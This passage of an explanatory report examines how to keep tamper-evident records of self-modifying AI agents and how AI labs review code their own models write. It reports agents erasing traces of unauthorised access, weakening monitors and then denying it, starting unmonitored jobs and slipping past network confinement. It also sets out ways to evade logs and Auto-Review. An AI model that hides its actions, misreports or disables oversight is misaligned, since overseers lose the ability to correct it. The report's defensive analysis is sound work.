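The outside party should also raise an alarm if an expected digest doesn't arrive. Otherwise an attacker could extend the interval indefinitely by blocking the connection.

### Why Git history is not enough

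Git already seems to provide such a record. Each commit contains a hash of the project's files and the hash of its parent commit, so the latest commit's hash depends on the entire history before it. Changing an old commit changes its hash and the hash of every commit that follows.

But Git has ordinary commands for rewriting history. A developer can amend the last commit or use a "rebase" to rebuild a whole series with different contents. In both cases, Git writes new commits with recomputed hashes and leaves the old ones unchanged. It then moves the branch, which is a name that points to the latest commit, to the new series. Anyone who opens the branch afterward sees a complete history with valid hashes. The old commits usually remain on the machine for some weeks, but an agent with a shell can delete them at once.

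A "force push" does the same to a copy on a server. Hosting services such as GitHub offer a protected branch setting that can make the server refuse force pushes and deletions. This stops an agent whose credentials only let it add commits, but anyone with an administrator's credentials can turn the setting off.

An outside copy of the files lets someone restore them, and even a saved commit hash is enough to show that a branch no longer contains that commit. The copying program should fetch from the original under its own account. It should also reject rewritten histories, because a mirror that follows the original exactly will copy a force push too and may eventually discard the only remaining good version.

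Even an intact Git history is an incomplete record of how a system has changed its own code. Whoever creates a commit can set any author and date, and a commit does not record which version was running at a given time. Reviews, test results, activations and rollbacks need to be recorded elsewhere.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

Companies that log their agents' actions mostly use their own formats. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common one. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops most internet standards. The draft is intended to become a standard, but it is one person's proposal and was due to expire on 29 September 2026 unless renewed.

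Every record has eleven required fields, including the time, the agent's identity and version, the kind of action and its outcome. "Failure" is a permitted outcome, so a log in this format can include the calls that version 42 drops. Each record also contains the hash of the previous one. Because even an extra space would change a hash, the draft prescribes a fixed way of writing out the data before hashing it.

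The format would need additions to record self-changes. It has an event for a changed configuration but no required fields for the parent version, the reviewers or the test results. Its "parent" field refers to the previous record in the log, not to the version the agent was made from. A company could put the missing information in the part of the record reserved for details.

The protection against tampering has three weak points. Signatures are optional and use the agent's own key, so an agent that can use the key could rewrite its records and sign them again. The draft recommends, but does not require, keeping a hash of each session in a separate system, and without that hash nobody can detect a recomputed chain. Each session also starts a new chain, so someone could delete a whole session without breaking any link.

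Deletion for privacy reasons is harder, because European data protection law can require a company to erase personal data. The draft replaces an erased record with a "tombstone", which gives the date and reason for the deletion and keeps the original hash so that a checker will accept the broken link. A reader can see that something is gone, but the next record's hash covers the original record, not the tombstone, so nothing in the chain protects the stated reason. The session's hash would also still match, since it covers the links between records. An agent with permission to write tombstones could therefore remove an awkward record and give a privacy request as the reason. A safer design would require a person to approve each erasure and would log that approval as a new entry. It would also keep personal data in separate files that the company can delete without changing the log.

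### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

Sharif presents the format as a way to comply with Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment or medical devices. It would not normally cover an agent that maintains a small company's software.

The European Commission's *Article 12* page states that high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The article's second paragraph, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces, requires the logs to help identify situations that could make the system a risk or lead to a "substantial modification", and to support monitoring of the system in use. A self-edit to a high-risk system could well be such a modification, so the logs would need to cover it. A third paragraph sets minimum log contents, including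 the time of each use and who verified the result, for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features.

Article 12 does not require tamper evidence. It mentions no hashes, signatures or storage that prevents deletion, and an ordinary log file that an administrator can edit could satisfy its wording. Sharif's draft also describes the second paragraph as requiring logging to follow recognised standards, but the adopted paragraph contains no such rule.

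*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission forum by the developer of a logging tool, argues that the Act requires records that an outsider can check without trusting the operator. The post is not a Commission position, and the text of Article 12 doesn't support that reading. The post makes a better practical argument, that a regulator will probably ask for the log during a dispute about the operator's own conduct, when an editable file is weak evidence. The developer recommends numbering the records so that gaps are visible, and having a second, independently written program check them.

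The duty does not apply yet. Sharif's draft gives August 2026 as the starting date, which was correct when it appeared in March. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed that date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

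Systems already in use before those dates are exempt until they undergo "significant changes in their designs", but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A system that rewrites itself could end its exemption with one of its own edits. Its operator would then need a reliable record to show which edit did so and when it took effect.

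## What an append-only record cannot prove about the system that feeds it

An operator who has to show which self-edit changed a high-risk system needs a record that is complete, true and unaltered. An append-only record can stop an AI system from erasing evidence already in the log, provided the storage and the external digests are both out of the system's reach. It cannot show that every event reached the log, or that an entry was true when it was written.

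A log is complete if it describes every event that happened, and truthful if every event it describes happened. Hash chains and digests compare the log only with its own earlier states, so they cannot prove that it is complete or truthful.

### An intact record with calls missing

Suppose the company in the invented example keeps version 42's history in write-once storage, with a hash chain and several witnesses. During one job the model makes five tool calls, and the third fails. Version 42 removes the failed call from the history before the log receives it, so the log numbers the remaining four entries 1 to 4. Every link matches, the numbers have no gap and every witness signs the digest. Exo's storage contract, which requires the old history to appear unchanged at the start of the new one, would not reveal the omission either. A history that grows from A to A, C satisfies the contract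 even if B happened in between.

The simplest countermeasure is for protected code to number each call before it runs and to write its own log entries when the call starts and ends. The failed call would then be in the log whatever version 42 did to its own copy of the history. But the protected code can record only the calls that pass through it. If the agent uses one call to start a script that contacts ten websites, the log will include that call but not the script's connections to the websites.

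Version 42 is a hypothetical example, but *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar omission in SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, and the saved record omits both the reply and the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the records lacked calls that the model had made. Nobody had tampered with the harness, and each record looked complete.

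An append-only log protects false entries just as it protects true ones. If version 42 recorded failed calls as successes, the log would preserve those entries. It would also preserve version 41's incomplete description of its change, which is authentic but can still mislead.

### Evidence that agents alter their traces

These omissions can occur without intent, but some agents have also interfered with the traces of their own work. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their message logs, but that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. According to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*, the firm Asymmetric Security reported in October that OpenAI agents had tried to erase traces of unauthorised access, though the firm could not determine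 whether they did so deliberately.

Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* mentions the constraints of a test exercise as another possible explanation. Either way, the missing evidence was a problem for the investigators. Digi24's *Raport alarmant* reports that the firm could not rule out access to sensitive data.

In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a post for the research organisation METR, Rein (2026) judges that current systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, since recent incidents left plenty of evidence. However, investigators can count only the attempts they noticed, so these incidents are weak evidence about how often attempts succeed.

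### A separate record for each party

One older answer to missing and false entries is to have every party to an exchange keep its own record. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) applies this to networks of computers whose owners may not trust one another. Each computer signs its messages and keeps a tamper-evident log of everything it sends and receives, which any other computer can request. If a computer omits a sent message from its log, the log contradicts the recipient's signed copy.

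Some faults appear only when someone combines several logs. In one of the paper's examples, a server has 10 units of storage to lend. If it grants 8 units to one client and 5 to another at the same time, each client sees a proper reply, but the two clients' records together show 13 units on loan.

PeerReview also checks whether a computer behaved correctly. An auditor feeds the logged inputs into a reference copy of the program and compares the results with the logged outputs. This works only if the program always produces the same output from the same input. Language models normally don't, and a self-modifying agent would need a new reference copy after every edit. The auditor can still compare the parties' messages, because that doesn't require predicting what the model should have written.

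Haeberlen and colleagues describe three limits of the method. It can't detect an act that affects no message to an honest party. It also can't tell whether someone reported outside facts correctly. A faulty weather station might log a light breeze as a gale, and only another station or a satellite image would reveal the error. Finally, a party that saw the fault can hide it by withholding its own log, and if the faulty party is an AI agent, its accomplice could be another copy of itself.

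Thorough checking also limits PeerReview to some hundreds of computers. If the system must eventually detect every instance of misbehaviour, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of computers. Accepting a small chance of missing a fault reduces this to logarithmic growth.

### How Hearsay tests a record

Dai and colleagues apply the same principle to AI agents, treating the harness's account as the one in doubt. They ran five coding harnesses on 14 short tasks. Eight tasks reproduced failures from production incidents, and six came from a SWE-bench collection. They completed 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 84 with GPT-5.5, which they used with only three of the harnesses.

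During each run, the harness wrote its usual record while a process outside its control kept a separate ledger. This "second writer" logged every model request and reply, every process start and every file change. The researchers then copied the records and removed, changed or added one message in each copy. They refined these alterations until a strong model, shown the original and the copy side by side, could not identify the altered one more often than chance.

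The study compares several ways of checking the harness's record. The second writer combines the ledgers of model traffic and processes.

| Basis of the check | What it can expose | What it cannot expose |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's own seal, such as a hash chain | Later changes by anyone who cannot recompute it | Anything false or missing from the start |
| A person or model reading the record | Some alterations, along with false alarms | Whether a reply is missing |
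| A ledger of model traffic | Messages that the harness left out, added or changed | A false result that the model also received |
| A ledger of the processes run | A command that failed, from its exit code | What the command printed |
| The model provider's own copy | A ledger that its operator has rewritten | Anything that never reached the model |

The researchers tested a hash chain by adding it to the harness aider and making aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

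A review of sixteen agent frameworks found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, but each framework writes its own. Language models made these judgements by reading the source code. A second model gave the same verdict on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks, but no person checked this finding.

### What readers of a record notice

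Records are useful for finding out what went wrong. In 74% to 91% of runs, three models named the fault that the agent had worked on when they had the harness's record. They did so in 17% or less when they had only the final code. They were much worse at noticing that someone had altered the record.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
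| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

If one record in ten had been altered, about half of Claude's flags would be correct, but only 18% of Gemini's would be.

Missing replies were even harder to detect. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected honest records more often (11 of 14) than records with a missing reply (8 of 14).

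Each model also had to quote the passages behind its answers and label who had written them. The models overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their quotations that rested on more than the agent's own words. An engineer who asks a model to investigate version 42 should therefore not rely on it to identify which parts of the history have independent support.

### Comparing two accounts

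The second writer's ledger allows a mechanical comparison that requires no such judgement. If $W$ is the set of messages in the ledger and $R$ the set in the harness's record, the two checks look for

$$W \setminus R \quad \text{(omissions)}, \qquad R \setminus W \quad \text{(additions and changed messages)}.$$

Each record format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines that divides the file into messages, and a short list of exemptions for text that a harness is allowed to write itself.

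This comparison would catch version 42 the first time a command failed. The model's request to run the command passes through the ledger before the harness receives the outcome, so the request would be in $W$ but not in $R$. The mismatch would go unnoticed only if someone had exempted trimmed histories from the comparison, an easy mistake after approving a change described as trimming.

The two checks found all 28 of aider's falsified records. In the more realistic tests, the checks received one unfamiliar record at a time, without the original for comparison.

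| | DeepSeek runs | GPT-5.5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Removed messages found | 43 of 44 | 29 of 30 |
| Added messages found | 38 of 43 | 19 of 19 |
| Changed messages found | 28 of 28 | 16 of 17 |
| All alterations found | 109 of 115 | 64 of 66 |

The GPT-5.5 runs are the better test because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before those records existed. The checks raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, though they reported SWE-agent's dropped calls in 15 of them. On the DeepSeek runs, the checks would have flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records with only the exemptions named in advance. The researchers reduced this to one by adding exemptions after reading the records, so one in 115 is not a fair estimate of the false-alarm rate.

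A lack of false alarms could also mean that the rules were too loose to find anything. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different run, and the checks flagged every one.

In another test, a model given the rules, the exemptions and the ledger tried to add a false message that the checks would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded, because the original check tested only whether the ledger contained that sentence. A stricter check lets each ledger entry account for only one message in the record. It stopped all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

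A false entry is hardest to find when the harness gives the model the same false information. The researchers created this case by changing a failing test's output to a pass before it reached the model or the record, so the ledger of model traffic also contained the false result. The process ledger, however, had logged the test's exit code, the number a program returns to report success or failure. It exposed the false result in all 11 cases where there was a failing result to change, and it raised no alarm in 14 control runs.

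An exit code doesn't show what a program printed, so a false statement about a successful command could still go undetected. This matters most for the last output of a run, which never goes back to the model and so never enters the ledger of model traffic.

No task lasted longer than seven minutes, and each harness stayed at one version. A self-modifying agent could change the format of its own history, which would break the comparison rule. Engineers would have to update the rule outside the agent's control and treat any change of format as a change to the gate. The ledger also needs at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it checks, and the researchers' version took 2.78 times as much.

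### Actions outside the recorded channels

A second writer cannot record an action that bypasses it. If version 42 contacted another model over an unmonitored connection, the harness's record and the ledger would still match, but both would omit the contact.

The countermeasure is to close every route that bypasses the logging process. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues confined each harness to a network whose only exit was that process, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. They also prevented the harness from writing to the ledger and gave the two processes that write to it separate database accounts.

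This does not cover flaws in the exit itself or services that several agents share. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had no direct internet access, but OpenAI reports that they exchanged messages and reached the internet through a service meant to supply software packages. A company that confines an agent should therefore log shared services separately and treat permission to write to a shared service as permission to communicate.

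### Recording an action before allowing it

Entries newer than the last external digest can still be replaced. Sending each entry to a remote log as soon as it is written closes most of this gap, but an action can still happen before its entry arrives. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the agent act only after a remote append-only log has stored the intended action.

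1. The driver asks the model what to do and adds the proposed action, called an intention, to the log.
2. Voters, which can be fixed rules or language models, read the intention and add their votes.
3. The decider counts the votes and adds an entry that commits or aborts the action.
4. The executor carries out committed intentions and adds the results.

The log accepts each type of entry only from components with permission to write it. The executor, which runs code written by the model, can therefore add a result but not a vote.

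This order would largely prevent version 42's omission. The intention to run a command enters the log before anyone knows whether the command will fail, so a function that keeps only successful calls can't filter it out. If the function later dropped the result, the log would hold a committed intention without a result, which a simple program can find.

The same entry would help with the lost bank confirmation described earlier, where the company had paid but version 42 recorded nothing. After a rollback, version 41 would find an unfinished payment and could check with the bank before paying again. The log alone can't show whether an intention without a recorded result took effect, so LogAct doesn't simply repeat unfinished actions after a crash. The restarted executor reports the interruption, and the model proposes ways to investigate, which the voters must also approve.

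The log also does not prove that the executor did what the intention described. Balakrishnan and colleagues consider what happens if the voters approve a harmful action by mistake. If the action damages only the outside environment, the log remains accurate. If it alters the executor, the executor can report false results from then on, and the log no longer matches events. If it replaces the voters, the new voters can approve every later action.

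Running the voters and decider on separate machines, under separate identities, protects them from the executor. An altered executor is harder to handle because someone has to compare the log with the actual state of the environment. A self-modifying agent alters its own code as part of its ordinary work, so its executor should be in the protected layer, with an outside process ledger to check its results. None of LogAct's experiments included an executor that rewrote itself.

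The voting raised an older model's average time per task on AgentDojo from 6.7 seconds to 10.6 with a rule-based voter, and to 12.2 when a language model could overrule the rules. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents encounter hostile instructions in the material they read. In a separate test, writing to the log took little time compared with waiting for the model.

The rules reduced successful attacks from 48.2% to 1.4%, but they also blocked many useful actions, which cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 81.4% to 49.5%. Adding the language model raised task completion back to 78.4%. The researchers derived the rules from the same model's runs on the benchmark, so the protection would probably be weaker against unfamiliar attacks.

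Availability suffers too, because the agent can act only while the log and all four components are working. If each of the five is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the agent is available

$$0.999^5 \approx 99.5\%$$

of the time. That is about seven minutes of outage a day, compared with a minute and a half for a single component. Spare copies can reduce this. The company could also let the agent continue without the log, but anyone who wanted an unrecorded action could then start by disabling the log. A self-edit can wait for the log to return, whereas a company might accept the risk for harmless work such as reading public documents.

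### A custodian who helps with deletion

An administrator who can delete a log might do so to hide a mistake, or because an agent made a convincing but false request to erase private data. External digests and witnesses would reveal the deletion if their holders refused to take part in it, but recovering the entries requires a complete copy held by a party the administrator doesn't control.

The model provider may already have its own copy of the model calls recorded in the ledger. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored versions of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs. Each matched the ledger's version byte for byte, and the two checks gave the same findings on both versions. An operator who had rewritten the ledger could not have changed the provider's copies to match.

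This works only while the provider keeps its records of the calls, and it does not cover exit codes or anything else that never reached the model. It also fails when an AI company tests its own model on its own machines, because the provider, operator and custodian are then the same organisation. Dai and colleagues regard a ledger with no independent copy as only a consistency check under the operator's control. No log design can reveal a deletion that every custodian agrees to.

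### Records too long to read

A harmful change can go unnoticed even in a complete and accurate record if nobody reads the relevant entry. In its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged. At half a minute each, one person would need about 583 hours to read them. OpenAI's own review covered millions of training and testing runs.

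Reading a random sample helps with common problems but not with rare ones. If five of 70,000 messages reveal the fault and an investigator reads 1,000 at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the five is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1{,}000}{70{,}000}\right)^5 \approx 7\%.$$

A mechanical comparison can cover everything, but it finds only differences between two accounts, so it would overlook a harmful act that both recorded correctly. A language model could search the whole record for such acts, but it might miss them, and the record may contain text that an agent wrote to mislead the model. Rein recommends treating agents' transcripts and outputs as untrusted input, and protecting the systems that record and display them as critical to security. A model that reads the record should therefore have no tools and no write access to the record.

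*AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden in which an agent may break a rule and try to hide the violation. In the model, a higher chance of an audit deters some violations but encourages the agent to hide the rest more thoroughly. This prediction is theoretical, and real agents may not respond to incentives this way. If they do, a company should secure the evidence before it pays for more audits.

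Self-modifications are usually few enough for people to read. At Ouroboros's rate, an engineer would check about 35 entries a day. The company could have someone read them all and use automatic comparison and sampling to check the much longer record of tool calls, with larger samples in the days after each new version goes into use.

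## How AI laboratories review code their own models write

The leading AI laboratories have far more code changes to review than the operators of a single agent like Ouroboros, because their models now write most of the code used to build and run the next models.

### How much code the models write

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure counts lines that entered production and that the company could attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but their estimate includes scripts and experimental code. Similar differences in definition caused an earlier dispute, when Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* questioned a claim that AI already wrote 90% of the company's code.

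Anthropic also measures how much of its research and development work Claude does. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026. Leading means completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the result. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

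Bodkin and colleagues cite Google chief executive Sundar Pichai's statement that AI writes 75% or more of the company's new code. This figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, which counts merged lines. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI raised the share of its computing power used for writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months, though the increase is hard to interpret without the starting share. All of these figures come from the companies themselves.

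Version 41 edits the program it runs on, and version 42 then replaces it. At a laboratory, by contrast, many engineers direct many copies of a model, and the resulting code may go into a product, a training run, a test or a monitor. The model that writes the code may never run on it. Claude Code comes closest to an agent rewriting its own harness. It had written about 90% of its own code by January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), though Anthropic's engineers direct the work.

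A fault can also be harder to undo at a laboratory. Suppose version 42's trimming function were part of the software that prepares training data. Restoring the old code would repair the software, but a model trained in the meantime would have learned from records in which nothing ever failed. Bodkin and colleagues point out that removing such a flaw means retraining the model, and that the flaw may go undetected.

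### Who reviews the code

At Anthropic, a Claude model checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. *When AI builds itself* says that engineers direct and review Claude's work, but it does not say whether a person must approve each change or whether the Claude reviewer can block one.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement, in which a model reviews every pull request in the company, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). The reviewer can open the whole repository and run code, which made it better at finding critical faults than a model that saw only the diff. Pull request authors change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The post calls the reviewer a support tool and warns that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. It doesn't say whether the reviewer can block a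 merge.

Neither document says how long the company keeps earlier versions or who can delete the logs. OpenAI's post mentions GitHub, so the old source code should still be in a repository, unless an agent has rewritten the commit history.

OpenAI has said more about monitoring its agents. In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) writes that security teams need, among other things, records that explain an agent's behaviour. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a model that reads the company's internal coding sessions after they end, including the agents' reasoning, and passes suspicious ones to people. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, still lists close monitoring among the safeguards for internal use. These statements describe OpenAI examining its own records. Revealing a deletion by the company itself would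 require a second custodian.

### How many faults the laboratories' reviewers find

Anthropic ran its reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This is useful because engineers had missed all of these bugs, but about two thirds would still have got through. Anthropic says its engineers wrote the code, so the result may not hold when one copy of Claude reviews code written by another.

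Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let their reviewer miss some faults so that engineers would trust the comments it does make. They want it to report a possible fault only if the expected benefit is positive:

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}} > 0.$$

Suppose a finding has a 20% chance of being correct, checking it takes half an hour, and a false alarm wastes another half hour. If the fault would waste two hours, reporting it is worth $0.4 - 0.5 - 0.4 = -0.5$ hours, and the reviewer should stay silent. If the fault would waste 100 hours, reporting it is worth $20 - 0.5 - 0.4 = 19.1$ hours. The rule therefore depends on a good estimate of the damage. A reviewer that mistakes the removal of a safeguard for routine tidying will underestimate the damage and may not report it.

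At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes and reviews code, so the writer and reviewer may share blind spots. To check for this, Trębacz and colleagues compared how often authors act on the reviewer's comments. Authors acted on 46% of comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% of comments on those written by people. The researchers conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both.

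This comparison covers only the faults that the reviewer reported, so a kind of fault that both author and reviewer overlooked would not change either percentage. In a separate test on known faults, the reviewer's detection rate fell faster on Codex's code than on human code when the researchers reduced the amount of computation it could use. That test also excluded faults that nobody had found yet.

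### What Auto-Review checks

OpenAI's Auto-Review can refuse an action, which the code reviewer cannot do. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that Codex normally works in a sandbox and has to ask before doing anything outside it. People used to answer these requests, which interrupted long jobs, so some users turned the restrictions off or approved every command that began with "python".

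With Auto-Review, a separate agent answers the requests. It considers what the user asked for, the company's security policy and the likely effect of the action. It should refuse actions that would leak or delete data, expose secrets or weaken security settings. Codex receives a reason with each refusal and can look for a safer way to continue, but the system stops the run after repeated refusals.

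In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and never reached Auto-Review. Auto-Review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found another way to proceed in four of those cases and turned to the user in the other three.

The published evidence of accuracy comes from OpenAI's own tests in April 2026, when the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking.

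| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests from internal work | 99.1% approved |
| Invented cases of an agent going beyond its task | 90.3% refused |
| Invented cases of hostile instructions, three kinds of attack | 99.3% refused |
| The same test with all kinds of attack | 90.2% refused |
| A hard set of recorded agent sessions | At least one action refused in 96.1% |

The approval rate shows that Auto-Review rarely interrupts work, but it doesn't measure accuracy, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. The other results are more informative, but all the invented cases are harmful by design, and real work may include harmful actions that they don't cover. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the misses in the wider attack test to cases that were not serious enough to refuse.

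An agent can also ask again in different words. If each request to do something harmful had a 9.7% chance of approval, independent of the others, an agent that asked three times would succeed with probability

$$1 - 0.903^3 \approx 26\%.$$

Stopping a run after repeated refusals limits this. Testers still found ways to mislead Auto-Review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee or as protection against a model that hides its intentions.

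The most important limit for self-modification is that Auto-Review doesn't check actions inside the sandbox. An agent can edit a monitor's source code there without approval. Auto-Review applies only if the agent later needs permission to publish or run the edited code, and that request may look routine. Detecting the edit is left to the code reviewer, which mainly leaves comments.

### What changed after October 2026

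Reuters reports that two OpenAI agents weakened monitoring systems during routine coding work on 3 and 6 October 2026, and that one of them then denied doing so. OpenAI already required Auto-Review for all internal use of Codex. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that no automatic system stopped either run.

OpenAI had expected Auto-Review to block attempts to get around security measures in general. After the two cases, it specifically instructed Auto-Review to make sure that monitoring is applied correctly and to block attempts to disable it. The April test results predate these instructions, so they can't show whether the change works. In Hossain and Mahmud's experiments with prompts, a written prohibition stopped some forbidden changes but missed others that had the same effect, which is a reason for caution. Auto-Review is in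 a better position than the agent in those experiments because it is a separate model and has no task of its own to finish.

OpenAI has also seen several agents start new jobs with monitoring switched off. The company was still monitoring the agents but not the jobs they had started, a gap that a better reviewer would not fully close. It therefore plans to require a monitoring safety case for every category of workload and to automatically end any workload that does not meet this requirement.

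A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The method comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that AI models are hard to analyse with the same rigour.

By November, OpenAI had put part of the plan into practice. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central service called Control Room. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now be linked to an approved safety case. The job receives an identifier and sends it with each request for model output, and the servers that run the model check with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitoring system triggers a stop, the job stops receiving model output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all jobs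 stop receiving output.

OpenAI put this check in the servers because the code for research jobs changes often and comes from many teams. Because the check is in the servers, an agent can't remove it by rewriting a job. But Control Room can stop a job only after someone or something has identified it as faulty, and the 35 seconds begin then. An agent could also edit a job after its safety case was approved. To prevent this, the approval would have to include the hash of the job's code.

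### Whether people can keep up

Anthropic acknowledges that human code review has become a bottleneck. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If a colleague still read every line, each engineer would have to read about eight times as much as before.

The most detailed figures on how such growth affects review come from an ordinary software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, each active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and about 90% of pull requests were labelled as written by AI. Not all of the growth came from AI. The paper's main estimate, based on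 comparing developers with one another in the same month, is that AI increased pull requests by a factor of 1.46.

Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The company made up the difference mostly with automated review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
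| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. People commented on roughly 65 of those 310, up from 39 of the original 100, so human reviewers were doing more work. But about 99 had no human reviewer, up from 11.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged changed little, from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

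These results don't show that review was as good as before. Developers reverse a change only after someone has noticed a fault and traced it to that change. If $f$ is the share of changes with a serious fault and $d$ the share of those faults that lead to a reversal, the revert rate is

$$r = f \times d.$$

Suppose that 4% of changes are faulty and developers reverse half of them, for a reversal rate of 2%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% while developers read less and reverse only a quarter of them, the reversal rate is still 2%, but the share of changes that leave a fault in the program has tripled from 2% to 6%. By this measure, Version 42 would count as a success for the five days before the engineer noticed the missing calls.

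A stable merge rate is even weaker evidence, because automated and more lenient review changes the standard code must meet to be merged. He and colleagues add that the company may have used AI for safer changes, and that their measures miss slow damage to the code. They also had no data on incidents, which would have been a more direct measure.

The company differs from an AI laboratory, but its reviewers were probably under less pressure than those at Anthropic, where output per engineer has grown much faster. Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Bodkin and colleagues found that human reviewers of leading open-source AI projects now write fewer comments per line of code. They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying he barely looks at raw code anymore, though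 one researcher's remark does not establish company policy.

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a change to a training method, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. At least one of them would have to understand each important aspect. If they could not explain the work, it would stop until they could. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for auditing AI laboratories that makes such understanding a condition for continuing.

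Audits like these would be good at detecting a general loss of understanding but poor at finding a single harmful change. If nobody understood 20% of the work, ten random audits would have an 89% chance of including at least one piece that nobody understood. But if one piece in 1,000 contained a harmful change, ten audits would have only a 1% chance of including it, and its authors might still explain it convincingly.

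### What outside assessors can reach

An outside assessor could test whether a laboratory's review works as described. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an early attempt. For three weeks in July and August 2026, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI, with access to internal code and documents. They found several flaws in the company's monitoring. OpenAI says it has corrected those that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups have not verified this. The public received a broad summary of the 61-page report given to OpenAI.

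In November, OpenAI expanded the arrangement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see source code, training data and monitoring systems where their work requires it. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Goodfire at models during training, and Transluce at OpenAI's own alignment tests.

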